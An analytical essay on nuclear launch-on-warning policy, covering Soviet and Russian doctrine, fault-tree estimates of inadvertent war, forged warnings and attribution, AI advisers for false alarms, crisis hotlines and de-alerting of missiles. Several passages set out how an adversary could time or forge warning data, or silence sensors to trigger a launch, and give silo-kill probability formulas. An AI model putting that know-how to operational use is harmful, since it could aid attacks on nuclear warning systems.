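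Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike. A *vstrechnyy udar* is launched before any warhead lands and corresponds to launch on warning. An *otvetnyy udar* is launched after the state rides out the attack, and he described it as the primary Soviet option. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* falls between the two and is launched after the first detonations. Western writers have often translated this last term as "launch on warning", which would make Soviet practice look more dangerous than it was.

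In Khromov's account, Soviet leaders would have used the minutes between the alarm and the first impact to decide on retaliation and prepare it, but could have ordered the launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig writes that they could respond to a warning with a "preliminary command", which raised the forces' readiness and made a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some locks. It also authorised the military to fire if further conditions were met. One was probably the loss of contact with the leadership, and confirmed detonations seem to have been required.

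The arrangement was expensive because a missile that takes off after the first explosions has to survive them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began hardening its newest heavy missiles, from the electronics to a black outer coating that helped them fly through a mushroom cloud. According to Khromov, the programme cost about as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier. The arrangement provided much of what American supporters of launch on warning wanted from that policy, since an attacker could not be confident of catching the missiles in their silos. It also reduced the incentive for decapitation, because the leaders could authorise retaliation before they died.

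Under this procedure, the worst immediate result of a false warning of attack would be a preliminary command. That command would still carry risk, because it would remove one barrier to launch and the other side might notice the change and raise its own readiness. But no missile would launch on sensor data alone, which is why Podvig considers the alarms of 1983 and 1995 less dangerous than their reputation suggests.

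Podvig does not claim to know whether Russia still works this way. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin described a Russian response that sounded like launch on warning, but Podvig is wary of reading too much into the remark because geography still gives Russian leaders too little time to launch on warning. The National Security Archive, however, takes the remark as strong evidence of a launch-on-warning posture, and Blair argued that the option became central to Soviet planning as the warning system improved. Dvorkin wrote in 2015 that Russian leaders could decide to launch once radar data arrived, before any warhead landed.

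Soviet officials had made similar claims to Americans in 1969 and 1970. Those claims are weaker evidence, because the Soviet warning system was poor at the time and Moscow had a strong reason to discourage a first strike. Khromov's notes are good evidence of how the Soviet system was meant to operate. Dvorkin's account is better evidence about Russia today, because it is more recent and fits the published doctrine better. Other governments should therefore probably assume that Russia can launch before impact and might do so.

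### A promise is easier to reverse than a missing capability

Presidents have been able to reject launch on warning as a policy while keeping the capability. Jimmy Carter did not make it American policy in his 1980 directive on nuclear weapons, but he ordered pre-planned options for it. Ronald Reagan ruled out relying irrevocably on it in his own directive, which also called for leaving Soviet planners uncertain. Blair remembered practising the procedure about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, years before it formally entered the war plan.

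A president can reverse a promise not to launch on warning within minutes if the missiles stay on alert, the crews stay trained and the plans stay in the system. A convincing false warning of attack might persuade a president to do so. The promise therefore provides a reason for restraint but doesn't guarantee it under pressure.

A promise not to launch on warning still has some value. Most of what happens during an alarm follows from preparation, and a government that meant its promise could remove the option from the briefing, stop rehearsing it and train advisers to recommend waiting. Dvorkin wanted both presidents to end the exercises as well as the policy. A leader could still demand a launch, but would have to improvise it against their advisers' recommendation.

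Other countries could not verify most of this, as Dvorkin admitted. He compared it to countries' existing promises not to aim missiles at each other day to day, which he considered useful even though they are equally unverifiable. The lack of verification also weakens part of the defenders' case, because an attacker who cannot be sure the promise will hold must still worry that its missiles would hit empty silos. For the same reason, the promise does little to reassure a rival who fears a first strike.

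### Estimating the risk of a false launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much danger a real refusal would remove. It models the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistakenly believed the other had attacked.

Their method is a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a disaster. At the top is inadvertent war. Below it are the false indications that could lead there, each with conditions that must also hold, such as officers passing the alarm up to the president and the president deciding to launch. If false indications of type *i* arrive *x*ᵢ times a year, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that all the necessary conditions hold, the yearly rate of inadvertent war is

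λ = *x*₁*q*₁ + *x*₂*q*₂ + *x*₃*q*₃,

and the chance of at least one such war in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The three types are ordinary alarms that reach a threat assessment conference, lesser alarms that officers fail to resolve in time during a crisis, and nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country. The formula treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate.

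For ordinary alarms, Barrett and colleagues used the NORAD figures from 1977 to 1983. They treated one US–Russian crisis every 50 years as the most likely rate and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They had very little evidence for the probability that a leader would launch on a false alarm, since none ever has. They counted only one alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, as having led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

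| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch in calm or crisis | If they might launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country keeps its submarines far from the other | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
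| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The ranges deserve more attention than the averages, because the high end in the first column is 350 times the low end. Barrett and colleagues checked that their means were compatible with 37 years without an inadvertent war, but this is a very weak test because that record can rule out only a yearly risk above about 8 per cent. They also used alarm data that were already 30 years old and treated the Russian system as roughly equivalent to the American one. They suspected that their estimates for crises and terrorism were too high, but the model also leaves out unforeseen kinds of failure, which would make its estimates too low.

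The relative effects are more believable. Keeping submarines at a distance helps because it gives officers more time to recognise a false alarm. The model assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved after the decision time *w* is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to resolve one. If resolving an alarm takes five minutes on average, 14 per cent of alarms remain unresolved after ten minutes and 2 per cent after twenty. Lowering the alert level half the time removes half the opportunities for a mistake, provided the other country cannot tell which half.

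Refusing to launch on warning would do more than either measure. If neither country's leaders would ever fire on sensor reports, neither kind of ordinary alarm could cause a launch, however often it occurred. The risk from terrorism would remain, because a bomb in a city is a real explosion.

The estimates can also be used to test the defenders' argument about deterrence. If an inadvertent war and a deliberate one would be roughly equally bad, launch on warning is justified only if it prevents more deliberate wars than it causes by accident. On the median estimate of 0.9 per cent, it would need to cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by almost a full percentage point. It seems unlikely that silo missiles could add that much deterrence when submarines already threaten retaliation. At the bottom of the range, 0.02 per cent, the required cut is small enough to be plausible.

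### Why an adversary spoils the calculation

The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random times. It assumes that a crisis happens once in 50 years and lasts about three weeks, so only about one ordinary alarm in 850 would fall within a crisis by chance. But someone who can trigger alarms at will could time every one to fall within a crisis, and a leader could then learn almost nothing about the danger from the historical rate of false alarms.

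An adversary can also make the resolution formula fail. Officers can usually expose ordinary errors by checking them, so more time helps. But a forger who has anticipated the checks can try to keep the warning data consistent until the decision time runs out.

Crisis procedures may make a false warning easier to forge. Barrett and colleagues cite Blair's finding that NORAD once gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one sensor was enough. During a nuclear crisis, NORAD even counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. If similar rules still apply, an adversary might be able to supply the missing confirmation just by silencing a sensor during a crisis.

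Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would not deliberately time an attack to coincide with a crisis, but warned that this assumption might be wrong. Their estimates are therefore best read as a measure of accidental risk, to which deliberate deception adds an unknown amount. A firm refusal to launch on warning works equally well against random and well-timed alarms, so its effectiveness does not depend on that amount.

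### Can anyone fake a nuclear explosion?

A state that waits for nuclear detonations before retaliating must be able to detect them. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a distinctive double flash because the shock wave hides the fireball for a fraction of a second, until the hot air thins. Satellites monitor for this pattern and for bursts of radiation. Ground instruments can detect the electromagnetic pulse, the tremor and the low-frequency sound, while aircraft and filters collect radioactive debris. In the early 1960s the United States also placed flash detectors around likely targets, in a network called the Bomb Alarm System.

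These signals are much harder to fake than a radar track, which describes a distant object that only a few military sensors can detect. An intruder in the right computer might invent a track. But when a nuclear weapon explodes at home, university seismographs record it, power and telephone lines fail, and millions of people see it or lose touch with those who did. An intruder who controlled every military display would still not control these sources. The evidence also remains after half an hour, so a leader who doubts it can send someone to look.

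That protection takes time to work. Instruments register the flash and the pulse almost at once, but the tremor from an explosion 1,000 kilometres away takes about two minutes to arrive. Witnesses may take longer to reach anyone in authority, and debris analysis needs hours or days. If the policy is to launch after the first detonations, leaders who want to fire before their silos are hit may have only data from the fastest instruments, sent through military networks that an intruder could have entered. Riding out the attack gives them time to use all the evidence.

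Explosion detectors also make mistakes. During the November 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, circuit faults reportedly made the Bomb Alarm System show explosions at two cities. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean. A White House panel suspected that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite, while many intelligence analysts believed the flash was a secret nuclear test, and the dispute continues. A single instrument can be as wrong about explosions as about missiles, but over a populated country other evidence would quickly show whether an explosion had occurred.

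Refusing to launch on warning is a serious obstacle to an adversary who can only manipulate data. Falsified satellite and radar reports might be enough to trigger a launch on warning, but if the state waits for confirmed explosions, the adversary would also have to fake evidence of the explosions or obtain and detonate a nuclear weapon. The policy also makes a hidden attack less useful. Such an attack could still destroy the victim's silos, but the first explosion would reveal it, and any surviving forces could respond.

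### Whose bomb was it?

A state that waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating can be sure that someone has used a nuclear weapon but may not know who, so its weakest point becomes attribution rather than detection. Around 1960, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and others described the resulting danger as *catalytic war*, in which a third party deliberately starts a war between two others. The early writers mostly imagined a smaller nuclear power drawing its protector into a war, or a rival hoping to gain power after the other two had weakened each other. More recent work adds terrorist groups and digital deception.

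The explosion is strong evidence of an attack but does little to identify the attacker. Suppose that, before the explosion, leaders considered a nuclear strike by their main rival ten times as likely as one by a third party. A single explosion is about equally probable under either explanation, so the odds stay at ten to one. The leaders should then be 91 per cent sure of the rival's guilt, well short of the 99 per cent in the earlier example, but they might feel much surer than that, and certainly would in a crisis with the rival.

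Forged satellite data could make a smuggled bomb look like a missile strike. If the data showed a missile launched from the rival's territory a few minutes before the bomb went off, the explosion would seem to confirm the warning. An attacker would need a weapon, access to the warning system and good timing, which is far beyond most groups. But the attack would defeat a rule that checks only for a warning followed by a detonation.

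Barrett and colleagues come closest to an estimate for terrorism. Their median rate for terrorist attacks that produce a serious false indication of a missile attack is 0.0006 a year if leaders might launch in calm periods as well as crises, compared with 0.01 for ordinary alarms. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the rate for terrorism falls below one in a million a year, largely because the model assumes that an attack and a crisis coincide only by chance. Barrett and colleagues point out that terrorists might create a crisis or wait for one. That would bring the crisis-only rate much closer to 0.0006.

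A third party might manage one explosion, perhaps two, whereas a first strike on hundreds of silos would produce hundreds. Leaders could therefore decide in advance that a single detonation will never trigger immediate retaliation. Podvig thinks the Soviet system could probably have absorbed a small accidental launch in this way. Such a rule is weak against a decapitation strike, which might begin with one warhead on the capital.

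Evidence about who was responsible accumulates slowly. Radioactive debris can reveal what kind of material the bomb contained and something about its design, but investigators need samples to compare it with, and a match shows where the material came from, not who stole it. Intelligence agencies would search for the people who moved the weapon. The suspected government could open its records and account for its missiles, though this would help only if others believed it. All of this takes days or weeks, and a state has that time only if it rides out the attack instead of launching after the first detonations.

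## Does a longer decision time defeat a deception?

A longer decision time lets officers expose most accidental false alarms. It also gives a deceiver more time, so it defeats a deliberate deception only if officers use the time to check sources that the deceiver cannot tamper with.

### Ordering now and firing later

Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, makes the most developed proposal for gaining time in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. Under this policy, which he calls "decide under attack", a president who doubts a warning would immediately order retaliation to be carried out a few hours later by submarines, bombers that had taken off on the alarm and any surviving silo missiles. The president would cancel the order if the attack turned out to be false, but it would stand if a real attack killed the president.

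Winnefeld wants to keep a president who doubts a warning from either failing to respond to a real attack or launching in response to a false one. Having watched many exercises, he thinks a president would very probably be uncertain in the minutes available for the decision. A delayed order suits an uncertain president, who could give it without first determining whether the attack is real. A president who survived a real attack could also change the response after learning more.

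Winnefeld argues that bombers, although their crews can turn back, are not enough to provide this option, because they are a small part of the force, are seldom on alert, and their communications might fail. He would also keep the silo missiles and the option of launching them immediately if the president is certain. Keeping that option leaves a serious gap against deception, because a good forgery is designed to make the president certain.

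Winnefeld concedes that one danger would remain. After a false warning and a delayed order, nobody could cancel the order if the whole command system failed, or if the president were incapacitated and no successor were available. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable if the failures are unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the means of cancelling fail by chance once in 10,000 attempts. If an intruder who faked the warning could also block the cancellation one time in ten, the danger would be a thousand times greater.

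If a launch order takes effect by default when the delay runs out, an intruder needs only to block the message that would cancel it. Planners could instead require confirmed nuclear explosions on their own territory before the order takes effect, much as the Soviet preliminary command apparently did. But a real attacker who disabled the explosion detectors might then prevent retaliation.

### Moving leaders and detecting attacks sooner

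Other proposals are meant to make waiting less dangerous. Ford (2010), a former State Department official, argues in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that the debate over alert levels stalled because measures against accidental war seemed to weaken deterrence of deliberate war. Ford would keep the missiles ready but use missile defences and a command system that could survive an attack to reduce the incentive to fire them quickly.

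Part of that system is mobile, with US command posts in aircraft and on vehicles, but a president has to reach one or at least stay in contact with it. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with this problem by assuming an attack would come only during a crisis. According to Podvig, it planned to move leaders into protected command centres then and disperse its mobile missiles and submarines.

Evacuating a president on a false alarm is a much smaller mistake than launching on one, but an adversary could still exploit it. The other side might see the evacuation as preparation for war and raise its own readiness. A president in transit might also have fewer independent people to call.

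Earlier detection helps little against most attacks. Chambers and colleagues found that even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes of warning, because the missile's flight time limits how much warning is possible. The exception is an attack on the president's location, where a few extra minutes might allow an escape. They suggest that reducing false alarms could take priority over small gains in warning time.

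Chambers and colleagues see more promise in "pre-tactical warning", meaning intelligence that another state is preparing to strike. Signs might include unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. Analysts can recognise these only if they know what normal activity looks like, and Chambers and colleagues say that American skill at this has declined since the Cold War. They regard false positives as manageable because the intelligence would prompt planning, not a launch. That is less reassuring if the intelligence is forged, because it would also make a later missile alarm more believable.

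### What extra time filters out

Barrett and colleagues' formula for unresolved alarms can also cover deception. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 false alarms are accidents, which officers expose in five minutes on average. The other ten are deceptions that match everything officers can see through their own networks. Sources outside those networks would expose a deception after an hour on average.

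| Time since the alarm | Accidents still unexposed | Deceptions still unexposed, internal checks only | Deceptions still unexposed, with outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 134 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 18 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 day | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At the start, one false alarm in a hundred is a deception. After twenty minutes of internal checks, deceptions make up more than one in three of the false alarms still unexplained. Officers who have searched for twenty minutes without finding a fault have good evidence against an accident but hardly any against a deception.

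A false missile attack is believable only until the warheads are due to land. If the screens show impact at 3:30 and every target is intact at 3:40, the warning was false. Extra minutes that let leaders wait until just after the predicted impact are therefore far more useful than the same number of minutes earlier in the flight. A deceiver could invent a second wave, but would then have to explain why the first never landed.

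Other deceptions have no such limit. False reports that an enemy is raising its readiness can continue for weeks, and a deceiver can supply new ones as analysts question the old. Extra time also does little to reveal a hidden attack, because without an alarm nobody knows there is anything to check until the first explosion.

### Which checks can the adversary reach?

Governments do not publish a list of the checks they would make, so the one below is inferred from how warning systems work. Its timings are rough.

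| Time available | Check | Could the same adversary reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Telephone a radar site and ask for the raw readings | Harder, if the call uses a separate line and the staff don't rely on the suspect software |
| 5 minutes | Compare another command's assessment | Yes, if both commands use the same sensor data |
| 5 minutes | Look for an advance notice of a test or space launch | Yes, if the notices are on the same network |
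| 5 minutes | Ask whether an attack makes sense | Indirectly, through forged intelligence |
| 30 minutes | Ask allies what their own sensors show | Yes, if the allies receive the same shared data; otherwise much harder |
| 30 minutes | Call the other capital | Possibly, by cutting the line or forging messages |
| Just over 30 minutes | Contact people near the predicted targets | Very hard, if officers use many ordinary contacts |
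| 1 day | Send observers to the supposed launch sites | Very hard, but the other government must let them in |
| 1 day | Buy satellite photographs from several companies | Hard, unless the companies share a supplier |
| 1 day | Search the warning computers for tampering | Yes, since an intruder may have altered the records |

Most of the quickest checks run through military networks, while the most independent ones take at least half an hour. A president with five minutes can do little more than rely on the warning system's own checks.

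Calling the other capital would provide little evidence about whether it had attacked, because a leader who had attacked would probably deny it. If guilty leaders deny an attack 95 per cent of the time and innocent ones 99 per cent, a denial lowers the odds of guilt by only 4 per cent. The call could still be useful for telling the other leader that no retaliation is under way, or for requesting something an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as access to a missile base.

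An adversary who learns a fixed routine also knows what to forge. A state could keep some outside contacts secret and vary which ones it uses. It should choose these contacts before a crisis, because officers under pressure will naturally turn to the screens in front of them. Chambers and colleagues recommend a crisis handbook that sets out what information leaders would need and how to gather it. The handbook could also record which sources share a network.

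### An AI that looks for a false alarm

AI might free up time by doing some of the checking. Sankaran's (2019) War on the Rocks article, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an AI adviser that would search for evidence that an alarm is false. Sankaran expects AI to add little speed to an already fast system, and thinks it would be better used to help people who fear starting a war by mistake while a machine keeps reporting an attack.

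The models for this adviser are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, two officers who showed restraint in 1983. Perroots, an American general, chose not to raise US readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Sankaran would train the adviser on past false alarms so that it could quickly test a new alarm.

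An AI adviser trained to recognise false alarms could work well against familiar accidents, but its training data would contain few deliberate forgeries, if any. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of accidental alarms and 10 per cent of forged ones, and wrongly labels 5 per cent of real attacks as false alarms. If it finds no sign of a false alarm, the odds of an accident relative to a real attack fall more than ninefold, while the odds of a forgery relative to a real attack fall by only about 5 per cent. A president who hears that "the AI found no sign of a false alarm" could easily miss this difference and become more willing to launch.

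An attacker could also try to make the adviser dismiss a real attack. A state whose forces can survive a first strike can tolerate that mistake better than launching on a false alarm, so it makes sense to let the adviser argue only for waiting. The adviser would also need evidence from outside the warning network, such as civilian earthquake detectors or commercial satellites, because the forged data that produced the alarm could mislead the adviser too.

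Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the research institute Chatham House, that using AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data. Messmer also warns that neural networks can raise false alarms for reasons nobody can explain, and that there is little data from nuclear crises to train them on. Human supervision may not be enough either, since American Patriot missile systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were involved in the decisions.

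For ballistic missiles, faster analysis would probably save little time, because officers would still have to wait for the radar. If the inputs are corrupted, it mainly produces the wrong answer earlier. The minutes gained could still help if officers used them to call people outside the system, but the temptation to use them for the launch procedure instead would be strong. Messmer notes that rule-based software reaches its conclusions consistently, which would make an error easier to trace. But an adversary who learned the rules could predict exactly which inputs would satisfy them.

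### The warning centre that never opened

The other side's sensors are an obvious outside source. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches. They began with a temporary centre where Russian and American officers would sit side by side to guard against computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Russia delayed joining because of the war in Kosovo, according to GovExec's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999), so political tension had already held up a channel meant partly for use in crises. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said that the Russians would not be able to manipulate the American data but could install their own secure lines to Moscow (Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center*, 1999).

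The permanent version was to be the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each country would report the time, place and direction of launches its sensors detected, the general type of missile and, for ballistic missiles, the expected impact area when known. The reports would arrive in near real time "if possible". Officers from both countries would run the centre and try to resolve ambiguous cases.

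The exchange would first cover launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles and space rockets, then expand in stages. Only the third stage clearly covered launches by other countries that might cause confusion, like Norway's in 1995.

The centre never operated. The memorandum barred construction until the two governments agreed who would pay for any damage, but that clause alone does not show why the project stalled. A study group at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences called the centre "potentially pathbreaking, yet currently non-operational" in *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*.

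Podvig thinks real-time links of this kind are as likely to cause an accident as to prevent one. Warning systems are already complex, and nobody can predict how a new connection will behave in a crisis. If Russia detected an attack that the American data did not show, Russian officers might suspect the Americans of hiding it. Some experts had also proposed placing sensors beside missile silos to confirm that nothing had launched. If a sensor went silent, the other side might suspect tampering. Leaders who believe such tools make crises manageable may take more risks. Podvig would rather remove early warning from the launch decision.

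Supporters reply that confusion is more dangerous when the two sides have no common data and nobody to ask. In June 2000, a senior American defence official said the centre would reduce the risk of an accident leading to a launch (Ellis 2000, *U.S.-Russia Missile Accords to Strengthen Strategic Stability*). Deception by a third party strengthens their case. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn warn in NTI's *Three Steps to Avert an Accidental Nuclear War* that hackers could insert a false warning and blame an innocent country. If the hackers corrupted only Russia's system, American data would contradict the false warning, and both governments would want to find the error.

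The design was less suited to easing a Russian fear of an American attack, because the reassurance would come from the suspected attacker. The memorandum also called for processed data that did not identify the sensors that produced them, so a Russian officer could not have told whether an American report came from a satellite, a radar or both, or examined the original signal.

Podvig's objection is most persuasive for automatic feeds that reach decision-makers during an alarm. It is much weaker for advance notice of launches, which gives officers time to clear up a discrepancy before liftoff.

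### Crisis links in 2026

Some US–Russian links have outlasted the arms control treaties. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June 2026 that the hotlines were working and that arrangements covering missile launches and major exercises remained in place, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). A month earlier, he had said the two countries were holding no talks on strategic stability. The hotlines can carry an urgent message, but without regular talks, the officials at each end may have little experience judging what the other side tells them.

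The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three-way dialogue on nuclear risks announced in Shenzhen has no timetable, and that Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' declaration.

US–Chinese contacts are newer but have recently been more active. The two militaries resumed command-level contacts in 2026 after a two-year break, according to Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus*. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that,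 according to China's defence ministry, the talks also covered how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

Before a September summit in Washington, American officials also announced plans for a US–Chinese hotline for incidents involving AI. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Such a hotline could let one government warn the other that its software was malfunctioning or that an AI system had entered a military network. It would be useful against an intruder only if its equipment and staff were separate from the warning system and both sides had practised using it before an emergency.

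## What does de-alerting prevent, and can false data undo it?

De-alerted weapons cannot be launched within minutes, however firmly a leader believes a false alarm. False data could still persuade the leader to make the weapons ready. Once the weapons are ready, a second false alarm could cause a launch.

### Ways to slow a launch

American missile silos already contain a switch that could be used for de-alerting. A maintenance worker turns a key in the silo's equipment room and pulls out a locking pin, which opens the circuit that would ignite the missile's first stage. The launch crew, several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it. Workers "safe" missiles this way to protect themselves whenever they enter a silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015), proposed safing the whole silo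 force.

To reverse it, a team has to drive to each silo, wait an hour for a security plug in the hatch to open, climb down and turn the switch back. Strategic Command estimated in 1994 that changing the alert status of all 580 missiles it then had would take about four days. But when President George H. W. Bush took 450 missiles off alert in 1991, crews safed them within two days. Blair, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated about half a day for 450 missiles. He assumed 90 teams, an hour for preparation and travel, an hour and a half at each silo and nine minutes between silos. On those figures, the first 90 missiles would be ready after 2.5 hours and the last after about nine.

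Other measures take longer to reverse or are easier for a rival to check. Karas's *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2001) compared several of them for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* proposed a sequence that starts with safing and ends with every warhead in a depot.

| Measure | Delay it adds | How a rival could check | Main drawback |
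|---|---|---|---|
| Safing switches | Half a day to four days for the whole force | Visits to a sample of silos | Nobody can see the switch from outside |
| Disabling power or guidance inside the missile | Hours, or days at most | Sample inspections and sensors on silo doors | Inspectors might miss a backup part |
| Blocking silo doors, for example with rocks | Hours | Inspections, because a pile of rocks could be fake | Crews must clear the door for every repair |
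| Removing warheads | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for hundreds | Inspections of a sample of missiles | Stored warheads may be easier to destroy |
| Keeping warheads in empty silos or submarine tubes near their missiles | Days to weeks | Monitoring of warheads and launchers | Takes one to three years to set up |
| Moving all warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | An exact count of every warhead | An attacker has only a few targets |
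| Keeping submarines at lower readiness | Hours | None | Gives a rival no reassurance |
| Keeping submarines out of range | A day or more | Asking a chosen submarine to surface | Russian submarines patrol too near home to do the same |

Removing a missile's guidance set would delay a launch about as long as removing its warhead, and the warhead could stay protected in the silo. Warheads might also take much longer to restore than planners intended. Blair once estimated that the US Air Force would need years to put them back on all its silo missiles because it had too few trained crews and too little transport equipment.

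De-targeting is much weaker than any of these measures. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim their missiles at open ocean from day to day, and Britain, France and China later made similar commitments. But crews can reload the real targets within minutes. Strategic Command accepted the idea as "an easy-to-reverse action", according to *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012). De-targeting might send a missile launched by accident into the sea. It offers no protection when a leader orders a launch because of a false alarm, since the crew would load the real targets first.

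### What a convinced leader could no longer do

A president cannot reverse safing while a warning is still active, as he or she could a promise not to launch on warning. Even the shortest delay in Blair's estimate, 2.5 hours, would end well after the falsely reported warheads should have landed. Safing also protects against forged launch orders, because an isolated missile does not respond to outside signals.

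De-alerting gives this protection only to the weapons it covers. If a state de-alerts its silo missiles but leaves its submarines ready to fire, a deceived leader could still use the submarines. The state also could not fire the de-alerted missiles before a real attack destroyed them. A state that has already decided to ride out an attack has accepted that loss.

### The re-alerting race

If two de-alerted states race to re-alert, the first to finish may be able to destroy the other's weapons before they can be launched. Each state therefore has a reason to start early and perhaps to strike before the other is ready.

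American officials have repeatedly cited the danger of re-alerting as a reason to keep missiles on alert. Ted Warner, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 1999 that steps to re-alert could "very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". In its 2010 posture review, the Obama administration similarly feared that lower alert rates would give an adversary an incentive to attack before re-alerting was complete, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* recounts. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* argues that de-alerting could also reduce the time leaders have to decide, because without missiles on alert they may have to take a provocative step early in a crisis when they could otherwise wait and see.

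Deaile and Mauroni (2015), in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, argue that alert missiles also force an attacker to plan a huge strike, because destroying the 450 American silos and their control centres would take more than 500 weapons. If the silo missiles were offline and the submarines' warheads were in storage, they write, a few weapons could destroy the bomber and submarine bases. This is a serious objection to removing warheads from submarines, but a weak one to safing. Crews could restore a safed missile within hours, so an attacker would still have to target all 450 silos.

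The simplest reply is that a state whose forces can survive an attack has no need to race to re-alert them, as the Common Dreams article on Cartwright and Dvorkin's proposal argues. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) tested a version of this argument by simulating nuclear exchanges between smaller American and Russian forces that were entirely off alert. In the simulations, crews could restore single-warhead silo missiles to alert in hours and all other forces in days to weeks. Enough of the silo missiles survived to retaliate, provided that both sides' missile defences stayed limited.

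Kristensen and McKinzie go further and call the race a "straw man". They point out that the United States and Russia already plan to raise their readiness in a crisis. In 2012 each had about 900 warheads on alert and could have prepared more than 1,600 others. They also estimate that if all forces were off alert and one side secretly prepared a first strike, about 88 American or 37 Russian warheads on silo missiles would survive. The 37 Russian warheads, they estimate, could cause more than 115 million casualties if used against American cities.

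These figures are good evidence that starting the war would be irrational, but leaders might still race. Going from no ready missiles to 50 changes the balance far more than going from 900 warheads to 950, so today's crisis plans are not a close comparison. In another of Kristensen and McKinzie's examples, an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten missiles. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, which they consider an unacceptable risk for the attacker. But the 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten might tempt a leader who already believes the other side is hours from attacking.

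### Would 500 alert warheads be few enough?

Several proposals would have left about 500 warheads on alert in each country. Some supporters argued that neither side could then disarm the other, so neither would need to launch on warning. In 2006 Podvig tested this argument by calculating how many missiles would survive a first strike. He did this for the forces of 2005 and for two hypothetical Russian forces of about 500 warheads.

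For a silo, the chance that a single warhead destroys it is

*P*₁ = *a*(1 − 2^(−(*R*/*r*)²)),

where *a* is the missile's reliability, *R* is the distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo, and *r* is the radius within which half the warheads land. If the attacker sends two warheads, the chance becomes

*P*₂ = 1 − (1 − (1 − *b*)*P*₁)(1 − *P*₁),

where *b* is the chance that the first explosion destroys the second warhead. Podvig set *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.05. For the most powerful American submarine warhead, *R* is 320 metres and *r* is 100 metres, so one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo and two have a 98.5 per cent chance.

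Russia's mobile missiles rely on hiding, rather than on hardened silos, to survive an attack. Podvig assumed that most would be in garrisons and that one warhead could destroy each garrison. With the 2005 mobile force, 21 groups of three missiles would be on patrol. He assumed that the attacker could locate every group and would need five or six warheads to cover the 40 kilometres of road around it. Any Russian submarines would be in port, where none would survive.

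| Russian force | Land-based missiles | Expected to survive | Warheads on the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 524 | 7.4 | 29 |
| 500 warheads, mostly in silos | 140 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 483 warheads, mostly on mobile missiles | 329 | 4.1 | 5 |

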